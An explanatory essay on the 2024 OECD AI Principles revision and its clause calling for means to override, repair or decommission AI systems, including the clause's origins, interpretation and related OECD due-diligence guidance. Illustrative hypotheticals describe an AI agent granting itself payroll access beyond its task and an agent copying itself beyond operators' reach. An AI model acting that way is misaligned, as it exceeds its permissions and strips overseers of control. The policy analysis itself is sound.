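# The 2024 Revision of the OECD AI Principles: Overriding, Repairing and Decommissioning AI Systems

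## What the OECD AI Principles are and what changed in May 2024

The OECD AI Principles are ten short statements about how companies, public bodies and governments should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. They form the core of the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, whose governments use it to compare policies and agree on common standards. In May 2024 ministers from the member countries revised the Recommendation. Their additions included Principle 1.4(b), the override clause, under which people should have the means to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

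### A commitment without legal force

Decisions of the Council, the OECD's governing body, are legally binding on every member that did not abstain, but its Recommendations are not. According to the notes that accompany the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation represents a political commitment, and the other members may expect a government that adheres to it to do its best to carry it out. The AI Recommendation contains no penalty for a government that does nothing.

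*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 revision, argues that the principles' non-binding status is a strength because each government can fit them to its own legal system at a pace it can manage, while adoption still amounts to a strong commitment to put them into national frameworks. The argument has some merit, since it is hard to imagine the United States, Türkiye and Japan agreeing on a binding AI treaty in the year or so that the 2019 text took. But this flexibility also makes a government's signature weak evidence of any change in its law.

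Only governments and the European Union have committed to promoting and implementing the principles. The Council separately calls on "AI actors" to do the same according to their roles. AI actors are the people and organisations that play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate it, such as a company that runs a chatbot.

The number of adherents has grown slowly. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's 36 members at the time signed up in May 2019 together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46 adherents, made up of the 38 members, which by then included Colombia and Costa Rica, and eight non-members. The European Union brought the total to 47, the number the OECD (2024) gave in its press release on the revision. Saudi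 Arabia followed in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) described it as one of ten non-member adherents. That makes 48, if the ten include the EU. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in July 2026, apparently because nobody had updated it.

Governments can have reasons to adhere to the Recommendation that have little to do with any single clause. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body that joined forces with the OECD in July 2024, admits new members only if they adhere to the Recommendation. Saudi Arabia became a member in February 2026, about eight months after adhering.

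### From 2019 to 2024

Work on the text began in May 2018, when the OECD's committee for digital policy agreed to convene an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's work into a draft in March, and the Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. A month later, at their summit in Osaka, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from it. This gave the ideas support in large economies outside the OECD, including China and India. But the G20 used the 2019 wording, which had no override clause.

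The first revision, on 8 November 2023, changed only the definition of an "AI system". The term now means a machine-based system that works out from its input what to produce, and whose output can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The revision added "content" to the listed outputs of predictions, recommendations and decisions, which brought in generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The Council also added that a system's objectives may be implicit, and that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment. The point about adaptation matters for the clause added in May 2024, because a system that keeps changing in use may need correcting long after its makers have tested it.

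The second revision came on 3 May 2024, and it went through the whole document. In outline, the five values-based principles now read as follows:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should bring benefits to people and the planet.
- Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should honour these throughout a system's life and keep a capacity for human oversight.
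- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and have enough information to understand its output and challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse.
- Accountability: AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

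The other five principles are recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation.

Besides the override clause, the Council added passages on misinformation and "information integrity", meaning people's ability to get accurate and varied information. It told AI actors to guard against misuse, deliberate or not, and against uses outside a system's intended purpose. It spelled out what they should disclose, including a system's capabilities and limitations, and asked them to practise responsible business conduct together with their suppliers and users. It added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability and urged governments to make their AI rules work together across borders. Finally, it moved two existing duties, traceability (keeping track of the data and decisions behind a system) and risk management,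 from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

The revision moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. In its report to the Council on how governments had implemented the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) reasoned that both belong under accountability because they apply to every principle and every phase of a system's life. The effect on the safety principle was larger than this explanation suggests. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from around the world to the five principles, and they repeated the exercise after the revision. Accountability now covered 32 percent of the requirements, a rise of 8 percent, mostly at the expense of safety. The safety principle still contains a general standard of robustness, the override clause and the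 passage on information integrity. Only the override clause deals with what people should be able to do once a system has gone wrong.

### The terms

The Recommendation defines five terms, but "override" and "repair" are not among them. Its definition of an AI system's lifecycle does, however, include a final phase labelled "retire/decommission". AI actors may decide to retire a system at any point while it is in operation.

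Overriding an AI system means stepping in while it is running to stop it or replace its output with a human decision. A safety driver who takes the wheel from a self-driving car overrides it. Repairing a system means changing the system itself, by correcting a fault, retraining it or restoring an earlier version. For example, a bank might retrain a lending model that has been turning down good applicants from one district. Decommissioning a system means permanently taking it out of service, as when a hospital moves its patients to another diagnostic method and retires the program it had been using.

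Three broader terms come from the debate about AI safety. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop a system in practice. A factory robot whose stop button staff test every week is more controllable than an identical robot whose button nobody has ever pressed. Researchers also speak of corrigibility, a system's own disposition to accept correction. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it should serve intend or value. A video service's software is misaligned if the service wants viewers to be glad of what they watched but trains the software to maximise viewing hours. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. This would happen if an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, copied itself to computers its operators could not reach.

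The Recommendation does not mention alignment or loss of control, but the people who revised it had both in mind. In response to a questionnaire the OECD sent in late 2023, adherents ranked "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values" among the important policy priorities, behind governance, responsible use and the safety of people. The report to the Council also cites discussions about humans losing control of AI as the reason for the override clause. This seems at odds with the blog post on the revision, which says the principles deal with tangible risks such as cybersecurity and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", because many people in 2024 would have considered loss of control hypothetical.

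### How adherents report

Governments account for what they do in two ways. One is a database of national AI policies on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the organisation's AI policy website. Twice a year since 2020, the OECD has invited a contact point in each participating country to report new policies, including a description, budget, target groups and similar details. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Adherents had reported 850 of them, so the database also covers governments that have not committed to the Principles.

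These totals are weaker proof of the adherents' "commitment and continuing efforts" than the OECD took them to be. The report lists more than 300 initiatives for inclusive growth, about 290 for research, 400 for digital infrastructure and over 200 for skills. These four figures add up to more than the number of initiatives in the whole database, so the OECD must have counted many initiatives under more than one principle. The report gives no total for the safety principle, only examples such as Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions and new laws on self-driving cars in Austria, Germany, Japan and elsewhere.

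The report does not count by clause, and the database does not seem to either. Each database entry covers an initiative. A typical recent entry, OECD's *Ethical Decalogue for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers ten mandatory principles from Ecuador's competition authority. A national contact point added it in February 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it in April. The summary mentions human oversight, transparency and data protection, but anyone who wants to know whether Ecuadorian officials must be able to switch a system off has to read the document itself. The newer OECD.AI Index is unlikely to help. The OECD (2026) designed it to track progress on the Recommendation, but it combines indicators into a composite picture of each country's AI capabilities.

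The other channel is a report to the Council. The 2019 text required one within five years, and the OECD delivered it in April 2024, days before the revision. The revised text requires another within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that. The first formal account of what governments have done with the override clause could therefore come as late as May 2029, and the second as late as 2039. The responsible committee can report sooner, and it issued interim reports on implementation in 2021 and 2023.

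Even a report delivered promptly might have little information to draw on. In the questionnaire, some adherents told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning high-level principles into practical measures, and several thought the principles would not be enough without regulation.

### Four questions for judging uptake

There is no official record of which governments adopted the clause, so the only way to find out is to read their laws and guidance one by one. Even then, similar provisions are weak evidence of borrowing. The OECD lists Israel, the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye among the governments that drew on its principles or reflect them. In some of these cases the link is explicit, but in others officials may have reached the same idea independently. Borrowing is clearer for the definition of an "AI system". The OECD reports that the drafters of the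 EU's AI Act and of the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted its updated version.

Four questions help to tell the cases apart. The first is whether the text is older than 3 May 2024. If it is, its provision cannot have come from the revised Recommendation, and may instead have influenced it, since the governments that agreed the clause brought their own laws and drafts to the negotiations. A later date does not prove that the provision came from the Recommendation, because the wording of a law published in the summer of 2024 may have been settled months earlier.

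If the text cites the OECD, the citation counts for more when it refers to the 2024 version of the AI Principles or to the clause itself. Many governments cite the Principles in a preamble as a courtesy, and the 2019 version did not contain the clause.

The next check is whether the text covers overriding, repairing and decommissioning, or only some of them. A rule that lets a human operator reject a system's output covers overriding, but it leaves open who must repair the system afterwards and whether anyone must ever decommission it.

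The Recommendation addresses all AI actors but is not legally binding. A national text may bind the developers of the largest models, businesses that use AI in risky settings, or only government departments, or it may also be voluntary. Who is bound matters because overriding, repairing and decommissioning an AI system require different powers. For example, a hospital can stop using a program immediately, but it usually cannot retrain the model inside it.

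## How the override clause was written and what its words require

The override clause is a single sentence. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", for dealing with any AI system that threatens to cause "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". They should ensure that such a system "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The clause comes from the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which ministers adopted on 3 May 2024. The Council has not changed the wording since.

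### The text before and after

The 2024 revision kept the first of Principle 1.4's three paragraphs and replaced the other two with the override clause and a passage on information integrity. In the version in force from November 2023 (OECD 2023), whose principles dated from 2019, paragraph (a) set the general standard of robustness, security and safety. Ministers added security risks to the safety risks that a system should not pose. Paragraphs (b) and (c) contained the duties of traceability and risk management, which are now under accountability.

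Readers could already find grounds in the text before 2024 for switching off a dangerous system, because AI actors were supposed to address risks continuously, and stopping a system is one way to address the risks it causes. But a company could have met that standard by assessing its system every quarter, recording the risks and continuing to run it, without giving its staff a way to stop it. Since 2024 the principle has also covered the means of stopping a system.

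In Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, ministers also replaced "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight" as an example of the safeguards that AI actors should implement. Giardini and Fritz classed the amendments to this principle as substantial and those to the others as minor.

The older phrase, "capacity for human determination", was stronger in one respect. It implies that a bank has a loan officer who can decide the outcome of an application, whereas oversight may mean that an officer reviews a sample of decisions each week. But people can oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute, too many for anyone to settle individually. The OECD said it made the change because people might repurpose or misuse adaptable systems. It first mentioned loss of control under Principle 1.4.

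The definition of an AI system's lifecycle also changed. The old definition had four phases, ending with operation and monitoring. Under it, AI actors could already retire a system during operation, but retirement was not a separate phase. The new definition has seven phases, ending with "retire/decommission". The OECD regarded the simpler list as "substantively the same but clearer", and pointed out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already used a similar list.

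"Substantively the same" seems to understate the change a little. Under the accountability principle, AI actors should manage risks in each phase of the lifecycle. Once retirement is a phase, they should also manage the risks of retiring a system, such as the danger to elderly people at home when a company shuts down the program that detects their falls.

### One sentence about losing control

The OECD explained its reasoning for the clause in a single sentence in paragraph 51 of its 24 April 2024 report to the Council, C/MIN(2024)17, which its digital policy committee prepared through its working party on AI. The OECD called loss of control a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023 and at the summits that were to follow in Korea and France. It suggested that, in light of those discussions, Principle 1.4 could mention the need for mechanisms to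 override, repair or decommission AI systems.

The report gives a thin justification for a new international norm. It contains no example of a system that people had tried and failed to stop, no estimate of what override mechanisms would cost and no discussion of who should build them.

Paragraph 52, which sums up the findings on Principle 1.4, is narrower. There the OECD saw merit in mechanisms "to retire AI systems" that risk undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour, but did not mention overriding or repairing them. The report's overall conclusions describe the same proposal as mechanisms to "address" potential harm or undesired behaviour throughout the lifecycle. Both are probably loose summaries of paragraph 51, but if ministers had adopted the wording about retirement, the principle would have included no option between tolerating a fault and retiring the system, even when a company's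 chatbot misquoted its refund policy.

The OECD's cited source for the summit was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it, as did the European Union. The Declaration is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which makes the risks hard to predict. They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

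The phrase links control and alignment, two ideas that people in AI safety usually keep apart. On this account, control fails because the system does something other than what people intended. The UK government, which hosted the summit, had framed it in a similar way. Its introduction to the summit named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk to focus on, and described loss of control as a risk from advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with their own "values and intentions".

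The signatories offered less on remedies. They gave the companies that build frontier models a particularly strong responsibility for safety, through testing and evaluation. They also encouraged those companies to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, particularly to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The Declaration supports the OECD's worry but does not mention overriding, repairing or shutting down AI systems, so the OECD must have found that remedy elsewhere.

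Others at Bletchley did talk about off-switches. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's roundtables, reports that the session on what scientists should do called for "non-removable off switches". Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired that session. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that AI in critical infrastructure "should have an infallible off-switch".

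The Singaporean minister Josephine Teo chaired the roundtable on loss of control, whose summary did not mention switches. Participants thought existing systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but thought the evidence too weak to rule out an existential threat from future models. They discussed rigorous testing and restrictions on development, perhaps even a pause.

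Governments did not agree to these off-switches as they did to the Declaration. The UK, as chair of the summit, published the roundtable summaries and stated that they were not government policy. The chair's summary lists the infallible switch among ideas for later meetings. The OECD did not cite either document for the clause, so any influence from them is a guess. The guess is reasonable because the UK government also noted that several countries at Bletchley had welcomed the coming review of the OECD Recommendation.

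The OECD's override clause is broader but less strict than the proposal at Bletchley for an infallible switch for critical infrastructure. It covers every AI system, including spam filters, but calls only for what is appropriate.

The concern behind the clause came from the governments at the Bletchley summit, but a rather different group had to accept the clause, and did. Of the 46 governments that had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023, only 19 appear on the summit's list of countries represented, along with the EU. Sweden, Poland and Mexico are among those missing. Nine other countries, including China and India, were at the summit but had not adhered.

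### Japan's earlier principle

Governments were discussing controllable AI more than seven years before the Bletchley summit. At a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Japan in April 2016, the Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed eight basic principles for AI development, including making AI networks controllable by human beings (The Japan Times, 2016). She said her counterparts had generally supported her call for further discussion.

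Japan wanted the OECD involved from the start. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Takaichi would ask for deeper discussions that included organisations such as the OECD. The meeting handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cited the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as a reference for a new international guideline on AI.

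In November 2016 the OECD held a forum on AI in Paris, the first event in its work on the subject. Susumu Hirano, a Chuo University professor and member of the ministry's subcommittee on principles for AI development, spoke there. Hirano (2016) noted in his slides for the ministry, *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, that people had to stand at an event that usually had empty seats.

The Conference toward AI Network Society, a body of experts convened by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, then developed the principles into a fuller document, the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017). The ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) counts nine principles, including controllability. An undated Japanese version from the ministry names loss of control (制御喪失) and opacity as risks that the guidelines should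 help to curb. It also describes the guidelines as non-regulatory and non-binding, as the OECD's own principles turned out to be.

There is good evidence that Japan meant this draft for the OECD. Tsuchiya (2018), a presentation at a United Nations forum on the information society, named the G7 and the OECD as examples of the discussions the draft was written for. The *AI R&D Guidelines* entry in the OECD's policy database describes the same purpose. It is harder to tell whether the OECD's experts debated a controllability principle when they met in 2018 and 2019.

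Controllability did not become a principle of its own in the 2019 Recommendation, which has clear counterparts for several of the other Japanese ideas: robustness, safety, privacy, human dignity and autonomy, and accountability. The Recommendation covers controllability only through the capacity for human determination, given as an example under another heading, and the sentence about retiring systems in the lifecycle definition. The experts may have thought this was enough. They may also have considered controllability a remote concern in 2019, when few people outside research had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

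Japan seems to have helped create the OECD principles. Jerry Sheehan of the OECD told Japan Spotlight that the organisation's AI work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". In a policy recommendation, the University of Tokyo (2023) credited the Japanese proposal with drawing international attention to AI governance and listed the OECD principles among the results. Academics in Tokyo and an OECD official speaking to a Japanese magazine both had reasons to be generous to Japan, and their remarks don't address the content of any individual principle.

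The OECD did not credit Japan when it proposed the override clause in 2024. The same report listed the Japanese guidelines among national documents "largely aligned" with the OECD's principles, although the guidelines came first and contained a principle that the OECD's lacked. So there is no evidence that the clause came from the Japanese draft, but the idea was not new in 2024. Japan had favoured something like it for eight years, and NIST had published similar wording in 2023. A later Japanese text that mentions controllability therefore did not necessarily take the idea from the OECD.

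### Four wordings

The OECD has described the clause slightly differently in four documents: the report to the Council, the adopted text, the background note printed before the Recommendation in the OECD's collection of legal instruments, and the press release issued on the day of adoption. All four give the same two triggers and the same three remedies, but the surrounding wording differs.

| Text | "as appropriate" | "safely" | "as needed" | Only in this text |
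|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD report to the Council, paragraph 51 | no | no | yes | nothing |
| OECD clause as adopted | yes | yes | yes | "as appropriate" |
| OECD background note | no | yes | no | "by human interaction" |
| OECD press release | no | yes | no | "robust mechanisms and safeguards" |

Governments adhered only to the adopted text of the Recommendation. The OECD warns that the opinions in any additional material it prints with a legal instrument do not necessarily reflect the official views of its members. A government that ignores the word "robust" has therefore broken no commitment.

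The adopted text includes "as appropriate", which the report's proposal lacks, but the dates do not show that diplomats added it to weaken a firm rule. The committee sent the Council draft revisions along with its report, which was dated only nine days before adoption, and the report may have paraphrased a draft that already had the qualifier. The adopted text also adds "safely", which makes it more demanding.

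The additions in the press release and the background note appear to come from Principle 1.2. The OECD used the phrase "robust mechanisms and safeguards" in its report when it proposed a capacity for human agency and oversight under that principle, and the idea of human interaction also belongs there. The summaries seem to combine the two provisions, and readers have done the same. Shavine Menaf's commentary on the website ai-regulation.com, *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, attributes to Principle 1.4 a call for robust mechanisms and safeguards that work "by means of human intervention", though neither phrase appears in that principle.

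The adopted text and the background note could differ on a trading program with an automatic cut-off that shuts it down for good once its losses pass a limit. People set the limit, but nobody intervenes when the cut-off acts. The cut-off could count as a mechanism for decommissioning the program under the adopted text, but it is doubtful that it would under the background note.

Menaf's reading has some support. The Council asked readers to consider the principles as a whole, and Principle 1.2 asks AI actors for human agency and oversight. The word "override" also suggests a person overruling a machine. A company with only automatic safeguards would satisfy the wording of 1.4(b) but be hard to reconcile with 1.2(b). However, the override clause itself does not require human oversight, which comes from Principle 1.2 and is subject to that principle's qualifications about context and the state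 of the art.

### Reading the clause closely

The Recommendation does not define "mechanisms". In Principle 1.2 the word covers a "capacity" for human oversight, so it must include more than switches and software. Instructions telling the night shift whom to call could count, and so could a contract obliging a supplier to fix faults within a day. The mechanisms should be "in place", which means that someone sets them up before anything goes wrong. The clause does not mention testing, but the mechanisms are meant to "ensure" that people can deal with the system, and a backup version that nobody can restore would not do that. The word "robust" in the press release therefore adds less than it appears to.

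The phrase "as appropriate" is the biggest concession in the clause. It qualifies whether mechanisms must exist at all, whereas the similar words in Principle 1.2 qualify only how AI actors implement their safeguards. Some flexibility makes sense, since a chess program needs no emergency procedure, while a system that sets radiation doses for cancer patients needs an elaborate one. But the clause sets no test for what is appropriate and doesn't assign the decision to anyone, so the company that would have to pay for the mechanism will make the initial decision.

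The override clause has no exception for technical feasibility, whereas the next paragraph of Principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms to protect information integrity "where technically feasible". A developer therefore could not rely on the argument that nobody knows how to correct a certain kind of model. It would have to argue that a means of correction was inappropriate for that model, which is harder to say in public about a system that misbehaves.

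The first half of the condition requires only a risk of "undue harm", so it can be met before anyone is hurt. Nearly every useful system carries some risk of harm, and "undue" implies that some of it is acceptable. A program that helps dispatchers send out ambulances will sometimes send one to the wrong place, as a tired dispatcher would. Harm presumably becomes undue when it is out of proportion to the benefit, or when people could easily have avoided it, but the Recommendation does not set a threshold or specify what the harm should be compared with. Paragraph (a) has the same difficulty with "unreasonable" risks.

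"Undesired behaviour" is harder to interpret because the clause does not specify who must object to the behaviour. Suppose that landlords in a city use a program to set rents, and it pushes rents up by keeping some flats empty. The landlords may be pleased, while tenants and the competition authority are not. The behaviour is not "undesired" if only the operator's wishes count, but if the wishes of those affected count, the landlords should have a way to stop it.

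The rest of the Recommendation gives the broad reading some support, because it refers to benefits for people and the planet and to respect for human rights. But the broad reading would be hard to apply, because almost every decision a system makes is unwelcome to somebody. For example, an applicant does not want to be turned down by a bank's program, even when the decision is correct.

The narrow reading, in which "undesired" means undesired by the people building or running the system, is probably the better one. The first trigger, undue harm, still covers outsiders. If the landlords' program harms tenants unduly, the clause applies even if the landlords like the result. The Bletchley signatories were no clearer when they wrote of alignment with "human intent", because the phrase does not specify whether the landlords' or the tenants' intent counts.

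Because the clause joins its two triggers with "or", undesired behaviour is enough on its own, even without a risk of undue harm. If a firm asks an AI agent to tidy up a customer database and the agent also gives itself access to the payroll, the firm should be able to stop it, even though the agent has done no damage and perhaps never would. This part of the clause best fits the OECD's stated reason for writing it, because people who lose control of a system may well see it do things they did not ask for before they see it do harm.

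Read alone, "and/or" would let a company comply with a single remedy, such as the ability to shut its system down, even if it could not correct it. "As needed" suggests a stricter reading. If a hospital cannot do without a faulty program that schedules operations, the program needs repair, and a mechanism that can only retire it does not meet that need. The more sensible interpretation is that AI actors may choose among the remedies when a problem arises, but that the remedies they are likely to need should already be available.

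The phrase "as needed" also sets no deadline for acting and does not specify who decides that the need has arisen. The same wording covers a car that misreads red lights, which needs immediate action, and a content filter that wrongly blocks messages, which can perhaps wait a few days.

Decommissioning is also impossible for some AI actors. According to the UK government, participants in one Bletchley roundtable observed that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once others have copies. The developer could shut down its own service, but that would not affect downloaded copies. The clause is about AI systems, however, and a business that builds a system on a downloaded model can still retire that system. The ability to decommission is therefore spread among thousands of operators instead of resting with the developer.

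The word "safely" matters because switching a system off can itself be dangerous. If software balances the load on a power grid, shutting it down abruptly could cause the blackout that its operators feared. The wording leaves unclear whether "safely" applies only to "decommissioned" or to all three remedies. It makes more sense with all three, because a driver who seizes the wheel at high speed or an engineer who installs a hasty fix can also cause an accident. In practice, operators need a fallback, such as staff who still know how to do the work by hand, and this may make "safely" the most expensive part of the clause to comply with.

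### Who has to act

Paragraph 1.4(b) says that override mechanisms should be in place but not who should provide them. Principle 1.2, by contrast, says that AI actors "should implement" safeguards, and Principle 1.5 says that they should ensure traceability and manage risks. The old Principle 1.4 also named AI actors, but in the two paragraphs that ministers moved to the accountability principle. As a result, none of the three paragraphs now in the safety principle names a responsible party. This looks more like a by-product of the rearrangement than a decision to relieve companies of responsibility.

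The Recommendation deals with responsibility for all its principles together. Principle 1.5(a) makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting "the above principles", which include the override clause in 1.4. The Council also calls on all AI actors to implement every principle according to their roles. No developer or operator can therefore claim that the override clause is addressed entirely to someone else.

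The OECD's report described accountability as the expectation that organisations will ensure that the systems they design, develop, operate or deploy work properly. After a bad outcome, they should also act to secure a better one in future, which comes close to a duty to repair.

The reply works best for decommissioning. Under Principle 1.5(c), AI actors should manage risks in each phase of the lifecycle, and "retire/decommission" is now one of the phases. Together, these provisions mean that AI actors should manage risks when a system is decommissioned. The lifecycle has no phase named for overriding or repairing, although both would normally fall within the operation and monitoring phase.

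The reply does not establish how to divide the work among AI actors. For example, a town council might use a program to decide how many hours of home care each resident gets, having bought it from a software firm that built it on a large AI company's language model. Council staff can overrule a particular decision, the software firm can correct the program, and only the AI company can retrain the model. All three are AI actors, because building models, adapting them and operating systems are all phases of the lifecycle.

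Under Principle 1.5, each of them is accountable "based on their roles". But if the firm delivered the program without an override function because the council never asked for one, the residents cannot get a wrong decision changed, and each party has a fair point in its own defense. The council can say that it cannot write software, and the firm can say that it built what the customer ordered. The AI company may never have heard of the town.

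Principle 1.5(c) mentions co-operation between AI actors, suppliers and users, but only "as appropriate". A careful council would settle the matter in its contract. Still, a principle that makes everyone accountable for a result is weaker than one that requires a particular party to build something, because accountability usually comes up only after the mechanism is found to be missing.

One advantage of leaving the party unnamed is that the mechanism need not belong to a company. A national authority's power to order a dangerous system off the market also counts, which a list of duties for AI actors alone might have obscured. The Council recommends that adhering governments "promote and implement" the principles, so a government can decide in its own law who must be able to override a system, who must repair it and who may order its retirement.

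## The OECD's guidance for companies on suspending AI systems

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) gives companies much fuller advice on stopping an AI system than the override clause does. Two OECD committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026. The OECD released it in February at the India AI Impact Summit, according to a notice from AusNCP (2026), the Australian office that promotes OECD standards to business.

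After ministers adopted the revised principles in 2024, they told the OECD's digital policy committee to write practical guidance on carrying them out. The resulting 2026 guidance takes its structure from the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older set of standards on human rights, labour, the environment, corruption and other matters. Under those standards, a company should carry out "due diligence", which means finding out what harm its business does or might do, dealing with it and accounting for the result. The guidance applies that process to AI.

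### Six steps and three groups of companies

The process has six steps:

1. Write responsible conduct into the company's policies and management.
2. Identify and assess the harm that the company does or might do.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell the public and those affected what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others to provide one.

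A company works on several of these steps at once. Most of the advice about stopping AI systems is in step 3, with a little in steps 1 and 6.

The OECD's guidance addresses three overlapping groups. Suppliers provide data, code, chips, cloud computing or money to those who build AI systems. Developers and operators design, build, test, release and run the systems. Users, such as banks and manufacturers, apply them in their own business. The description of developers and operators lists the lifecycle phases up to operation and monitoring but leaves out retirement, which the 2024 revision had made a separate phase. The full list appears only in an endnote.

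The OECD's expectations of a company depend on its part in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop and remedy it, and one that contributes to harm should end its contribution. A company connected to the harm only through a customer or supplier should use whatever influence it has over that business.

This partly settles how to divide the work when several companies are involved in one system, which the override clause leaves open. Suppose a private care provider, rather than the town council in the earlier example, uses the home-care program. If the program wrongly cuts a resident's hours, the provider is causing the harm and should stop. The software firm that delivered the program without an override function may be contributing to the harm, and the AI company whose model the firm used is probably only indirectly connected to it.

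The software firm could dispute this. The OECD does not count minor contributions, and its example is more serious. In it, a company sells a staff-monitoring system that lacks enough safeguards to a customer with a record of illegal union-busting. The customer's record and the intended use of the product both count against the seller. A firm that sold an ordinary program to a reputable care provider has a better defence, even if the program had no override.

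The OECD suggests that, after a sale, a company could influence a customer by restricting services the AI system needs to run, such as updates, customer support and servers. The AI company could therefore stop the care provider's program remotely, without knowing anything about the residents.

### Voluntary, with a complaints procedure

The guidance is voluntary for companies. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations that governments have promised to promote, and the OECD treats them as separate from legal liability. The OECD also warns companies not to rely on the AI guidance as a blueprint for complying with any law.

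Unlike the AI Recommendation, the Guidelines have a complaints procedure. Any person or organisation can bring a case about a company's conduct to a government-run office called a National Contact Point. The office offers mediation and must issue a final statement when the case ends. The OECD suggests that these offices use the AI guidance to inform their decisions.

A resident whose care was cut could therefore complain under the Guidelines, but not under the override clause, that the provider had no way to suspend the program. The office could not fine the provider but could make recommendations.

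### Who stops a system, and when

Before releasing an AI system, a company should have a response plan. According to the OECD, the plan could set out the risks that would justify restricting the system and the signs that it is departing from expected behaviour. It could also name the members of the response team and the decisions each is responsible for. The team would be drawn from IT, security, legal, communications and business staff, developers and outside experts.

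The plan should also cover how far the company automates decisions, how widely it shares authority and how binding its procedures are. The OECD doesn't recommend an answer to any of these. Suppose a junior engineer at a bank notices that a program is freezing customers' accounts at random. The bank might let her stop it at once or make her call a director first, and either plan could fit the OECD's description.

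Elsewhere the guidance gives senior management oversight of AI and makes senior staff responsible for ensuring that harmful activities cease. For a fast-moving fault, this places the decision to suspend a system too high in the company, unless senior staff have delegated it beforehand.

The OECD sets a lower threshold for intervening in a system than for withdrawing it. Companies should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system quickly when its performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. The OECD considers it important to stop developing and deploying a system only when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring. The AI agent from the earlier example, which gave itself access to the payroll, would call for a quick response because nobody intended it to do that, but the company would not yet have to withdraw the agent altogether.

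This two-level approach seems sensible. It is compatible with the override clause, because the clause is about having the means to intervene, while the guidance's higher threshold is about when a company should use the most drastic of them.

For misuse by customers, the OECD lists measures that run roughly from mild to severe:

- refusing to serve particular users or groups
- limiting how many outputs the system can produce in an hour
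- filtering its outputs or removing features
- prohibiting certain uses
- suspending the system, temporarily or permanently.

Suspension's place on this list is odd because it makes suspension look like a response only to people who abuse a system. A system that goes wrong by itself may need to be suspended just as much, and the box that explains suspension does not limit it to cases of abuse.

That box is mostly about what happens after a system has stopped. A company's procedure can include a process for authorising the system's return. The company should first test the system extensively, ideally with outsiders, and the OECD wants "a high bar" for bringing back a model that is demonstrably capable of causing harm. If no fix is good enough, the company should turn to alternatives, such as decommissioning the model or working with other companies and governments on an industry-wide response.

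The OECD does not specify who should authorise restarting a suspended system. If the decision belongs to a manager whose department loses revenue while the system is off, that manager may soon relax the standard for restarting it. An outside tester would help, but the OECD describes outside involvement only as ideal.

The OECD cites Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, as the source for this box. That OECD paper sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident in which AI caused harm. Perset and colleagues state in the introduction that they provide no specific guidelines on corrective action after an incident. The citation is probably a mistake, and a company that consults the paper for help with a suspension is unlikely to find much.

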